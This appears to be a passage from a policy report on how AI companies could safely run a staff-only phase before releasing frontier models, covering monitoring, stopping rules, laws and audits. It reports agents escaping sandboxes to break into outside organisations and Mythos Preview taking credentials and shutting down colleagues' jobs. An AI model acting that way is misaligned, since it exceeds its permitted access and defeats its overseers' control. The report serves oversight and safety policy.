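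Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models. The Hugging Face break-in supports this. OpenAI had never planned to release the main model involved, so no decision about public release would have prevented the break-in.

Permanent internal use also leaves more time for accidents and theft. If the chance of someone stealing a model were 5% a year, it would be about 0.6% over a six-week staff phase but 23% over five years. A five-year-old model may no longer be worth stealing, but a company that keeps replacing its private model with a better one will always have something valuable to protect. Releasing a model through a website doesn't make its weights harder to steal, but a theft may do more damage if nobody outside the company has had a chance to prepare for what the model can do.

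Outsiders would also have fewer chances to find faults that staff miss, such as the sandbox weakness that a partner found with Mythos 5.1. A company could still invite evaluators, but it would choose them and decide what they saw, and it would have no launch deadline for carrying out their recommendations.

People who don't know what AI can do can't prepare for it. METR gives the example of image generators, which can produce convincing photographs of things that never happened. Someone who doesn't know this may believe a fake photograph they might otherwise have questioned. Mills says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have unreleased models far more powerful than those they sell. If the companies stopped releasing new models, governments and the public would have to judge the state of AI from products that fell further behind every year.

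The most serious objection is that internal use could concentrate power. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could use its best model to do AI research and build a better model, which would speed up the research further. The leading company could then extend its lead, and if it kept the models to itself, competitors, customers and governments might not notice. Stix and colleagues fear that such a company could gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly.

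Parts of this scenario may never happen. Several companies are still close competitors, which is one safeguard. Another is that employees may speak out, as more than two dozen people did when they told a reporter about their employers' unreleased models. But that safeguard weakens as companies need fewer people. Suppose an executive wants to use a model for something illegal, and each person whose help is necessary has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If the plan needs 50 people, there is only an 8% chance that nobody reports it. If agents do most of the work and the plan needs five people, that chance rises to 77%. Agents may refuse to help, as some did during the Hugging Face break-in, but a company can train a version that refuses nothing.

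Developers have a strong case for keeping a dangerous model from the public while they work out how to release it safely. The same argument is much weaker as a justification for using the model privately for years, because most of the dangers to bystanders remain and fewer people can notice them. A company that thinks a model is too dangerous to release can also stop using it. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI gave up whatever work the model could have done, but this protects outsiders far better than leaving the model running for staff.

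## Conditions for a sound staff-first stage

Switching a model off, as OpenAI did with the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, makes sense when nobody can use it safely. Most new models are less dangerous, and for those a company needs a staff phase that reveals faults before they hurt many people. The failures described so far suggest eight conditions for such a phase, listed roughly in the order a company would have to meet them.

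| Condition | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A check before any staff use | Employees connect an untested model to the company's systems | Days or weeks of delay |
| A small first group | Thousands of people meet the same fault at once | Rare faults take longer to appear |
| Limits on what the model may touch | Mythos Preview took credentials and shut down colleagues' jobs | Slower work and less evidence about real use |
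| Recording of use | OpenAI found out late about the Hugging Face break-in | Computing power and employees' privacy |
| Written stopping rules | Biotrial gave five volunteers another dose after the sixth fell ill | False alarms that interrupt work |
| Widening by decision, not by default | Anthropic went from a one-day check to widespread use | Time spent on reviews |
| A genuine opt-out | Employees who refuse fall behind their colleagues | Keeping the previous model running |
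| Outside users before the public | Google tested Buzz only on its own staff | Leaks to rivals and some risk to the outsiders |

### How the conditions would work

The check has to include the kind of work staff will give the model. Anthropic's 24-hour check left too little time for long agentic sessions, so a week seems a more sensible minimum for a model that can work unattended for hours. The company also needs to seal the test environment before the check begins, because the models that broke into outside organisations in 2026 did so during tests.

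A small first group finds common faults with far fewer incidents than a large one. Suppose 50 employees each give the model 20 tasks a day. In two working weeks they give it 10,000 tasks, so they are almost certain to encounter a fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, and it will happen about ten times. If 3,000 employees all started on the first day, it would happen about 600 times in the same period. But the small group has only about a 10% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, so the company has to widen access to find the rarer ones.

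In the first weeks, the model should have no internet access, no credentials beyond those its task requires, and no access to live services or to the files of employees who aren't taking part. Tight limits will probably lead the model to try to get around them more often, as Mythos Preview did when it lacked access. The company can learn from those attempts, provided the limits hold.

Records help only if somebody examines them in time. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI increased monitoring of its agents for this reason after the Hugging Face break-in.

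A stopping rule should name an observable event that triggers a pause, such as the model using credentials nobody gave it. It should also specify who must pause access and what evidence the company needs before restoring it. Such rules will produce false alarms, which can take up a lot of staff time. If staff run 100,000 agent sessions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, reviewing the 100 false alarms at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours.

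Any increase in users, permissions or session length needs a decision by someone who has read the incident records and whose own deadline doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody decides, access should stay as it is. That person should also be able to move the model back a step after an update.

Employees who decline the new model should be able to keep the previous one. The company should also recruit some outside users from groups missing from both its staff and its trusted partners, such as elderly people.

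### OpenAI's changes of August 2026

On 18 August 2026, four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced changes that meet several of these conditions. It also had reason to act because it had determined on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

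For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some Astra training continued in environments that met the new security requirements. This partial pause may be a sensible way to apply a rule meant to buy time, but "pausing development" could have meant stopping much more. A stopping rule should therefore list the activities that must stop.

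OpenAI also rebuilt much of its research environment. Code written by models must now run in stronger sandboxes, and breaking out of one should no longer be enough to reach the internet. The company also reduced standing permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, like the one its agents had escaped through.

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a good stopping rule because the people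 who want to continue have to justify it.

These safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the use it covers, and it says the security work has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." In mid-August, many Astra workloads had still not resumed.

Most of the changes concern training and evaluations, although OpenAI also extended the new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. The company announced no rule about which employees get a model first, how access widens or whether anyone can decline.

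### What companies said in November 2025

Nine months earlier, companies had described much looser arrangements in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. One company had completed its external safety tests before broad internal deployment, and another only afterwards. A third company had completed only the tests for hacking, scheming (a model hiding its real aims) and situational awareness (which includes a model recognising when it is being tested) before that deployment.

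One company had no formal risk-management requirements for internal deployment, while another required the same effort as for external deployment. Only one company selected logging all internal inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days. None selected live monitoring or the analysis of all internal interactions.

The survey probably understates what companies were doing, since some wrote their own answers instead of choosing from the options. When asked about specific safeguards, for instance, OpenAI referred to its framework and explained that models at the Critical level would need extra safeguards during development, even if no one outside the company ever used those models. OpenAI said it had no such models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

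The model came before the rewritten framework was ready. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation on 1 September. The company has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved versions of a model) among the steps it took to protect internal use.

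Monitoring has improved a lot since the survey, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. But both companies made some of their most important changes after an incident, which is a reason for rules they can't postpone.

### What the law requires

California and New York have nearly identical laws on internal use, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies can sign.

| Rule | Regular report on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents | Start |
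|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | To the Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | To the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on another schedule the department's AI office accepts | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | To the European AI Office, in a report on each model | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began |

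*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, sets out who has these duties. Developers that have revenues above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations must file the regular reports. All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report incidents. If an incident creates an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

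Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, failing to follow the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation. A stopping rule in the framework is therefore legally binding, but this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

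As of early December 2026, New York's law is not yet in force. Its framework duties begin on 1 January, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Companies can already register, and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it will take effect in 2027.

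The EU's position is less clear. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers internal use. The Code, however, counts a company's own use of its model as "use". Signatories must describe how a model helps to develop or evaluate other models. They must also protect against insider threats and against models that try to copy themselves to outside systems. Companies that haven't signed can comply with the Act in other ways.

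None of these rules would guarantee a sound staff phase. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards for what companies disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Both states also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so giving a new model to staff doesn't trigger the required public report. With quarterly reporting, a six-week staff phase like Mythos Preview's could begin and end between two reports.

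The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to defeat its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, defends transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is fair, since a law prescribing a 24-hour check would already look inadequate. But a law could require a report before wide staff use begins without prescribing what the company must test.

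### What a risk report should contain

Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide, published by the research organisation IAPS, to fill the gap these laws leave. They recommend that a company make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. The safety case should cover both misbehaviour by the model and misuse by insiders, using the three headings METR applied to rogue deployments.

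For means, the company might report what share of its own software tasks the model can complete and how well it can evade monitoring. For motive, the company would describe tests that appear to give the model an unwatched chance to do harm, along with any misbehaviour during staff use. The guide sets a deliberately low threshold for including such incidents. For opportunity, the company would list the model's permissions and the results of attempts to defeat its safeguards. For insiders, it would report how it vets staff and how many people have each level of access.

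A new report is due within 14 days if the earlier safety case no longer holds, and quarterly reports are due to catch gradual changes. Companies should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. The last two requirements are the most useful, because without them a reader can't tell whether a company left out a test for a good reason.

The guide has two weaknesses as a standard for staff use. It doesn't cover mistakes a model makes because it lacks ability, though bad advice from agents contributed to the incidents at Amazon and Meta. It also treats adding a single tool as a minor change that need not bring a system into scope. One new tool can expose a fault that months of earlier use could not, so a company should at least ask what each new tool makes possible.

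Reports can also expose sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues warn that details about internal use could reveal a company's research strategy, push rivals to speed up their own work, or help a misaligned model evade its safeguards. They suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. Maheshwari and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex. These arrangements reduce the danger, but the public must then trust that someone competent reads the full version.

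### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Employees could still use the model for other work during the wait. The company could then learn about the model before depending on it, and any hidden fault would have less chance to affect its successor. If the rule had applied to Mythos Preview from the first day of staff access, Anthropic could not have used it to develop the next model until 25 April, or 25 May with the longer wait.

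Regulators could use the staff-first stage to read a risk report and respond. Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The delay would help only if someone had the power to extend it when the report's findings were bad.

The proposal has difficulties. Someone has to decide what counts as "much stronger", and a company could divide one large improvement into several small ones. A company that keeps a model away from AI research also learns nothing about how it behaves there, though researchers could find out by giving the model research tasks in a sealed environment and discarding the results. Because of competition, the rule would have to bind every leading company.

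Evaluators inside the company would see logs and incidents that visiting evaluators miss. They might also adopt the company's outlook, especially if the company can end their access. A public body should therefore appoint them and hear from them directly.

Large firms may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Suppose evaluators and extra monitoring cost $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 4% for one with $500 million. Amodei runs one of the companies that could most easily pay. This risk is a reason to tie the duties to a model's abilities and to let smaller developers share evaluators, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

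### Internal audit

A company could start an internal audit function without waiting for a law. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, go out of date fastest and delay releases.

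For a staff phase, the other two kinds are probably more worthwhile. An auditor could send a forbidden test request through every route to a model and check whether the logs recorded it. That might have exposed the setting that switched off blocking and logging in the contractors' chats with Anthropic's models. An auditor could also check whether warnings reach the people who can act on them. At OpenAI, they did not before the Hugging Face break-in.

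Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company with an annual audit could go through three staff phases between audits. More frequent audits would take more of the safety teams' time. A short review before each expansion of access, with a fuller audit once a year, seems a reasonable compromise.

Internal auditors may be reluctant to embarrass a founder or delay a launch that affects their own shares. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists and gives them different levels of access, so that fewer people see the most sensitive material. The EU Code already requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or its equivalent. But auditors can only inform a board, and a board that wants an early launch can ignore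 them. Amodei's evaluators would be more useful in that case, provided they also reported to a regulator.

### Delay and lost evidence

Meeting the eight conditions need not delay a public release by much. A one-week check, two weeks with a small group and four weeks of gradually expanding access take seven weeks in total, one week longer than Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement.

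The delay would affect employees more, since most of them would get the model three weeks later. If it made them four times as productive as they would be without AI, each would lose up to nine weeks of unaided work, minus whatever the previous model already contributed. That is a large loss for a routine update, so a company should shorten the steps when a new model closely resembles one that staff already use safely. The delay is easier to justify for a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

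Restrictions can also hide faults. Employees can't learn whether a model would publish a colleague's work if it has no internet access, or whether it would delete a live system if it never touches one. Companies can recover some of this evidence with realistic copies of their systems and decoy credentials that only raise an alarm, but these have the same limits as other simulated tests. At some point a few employees have to give the model real access while someone who can stop it watches, because otherwise the company's customers will be the first to give it that access.
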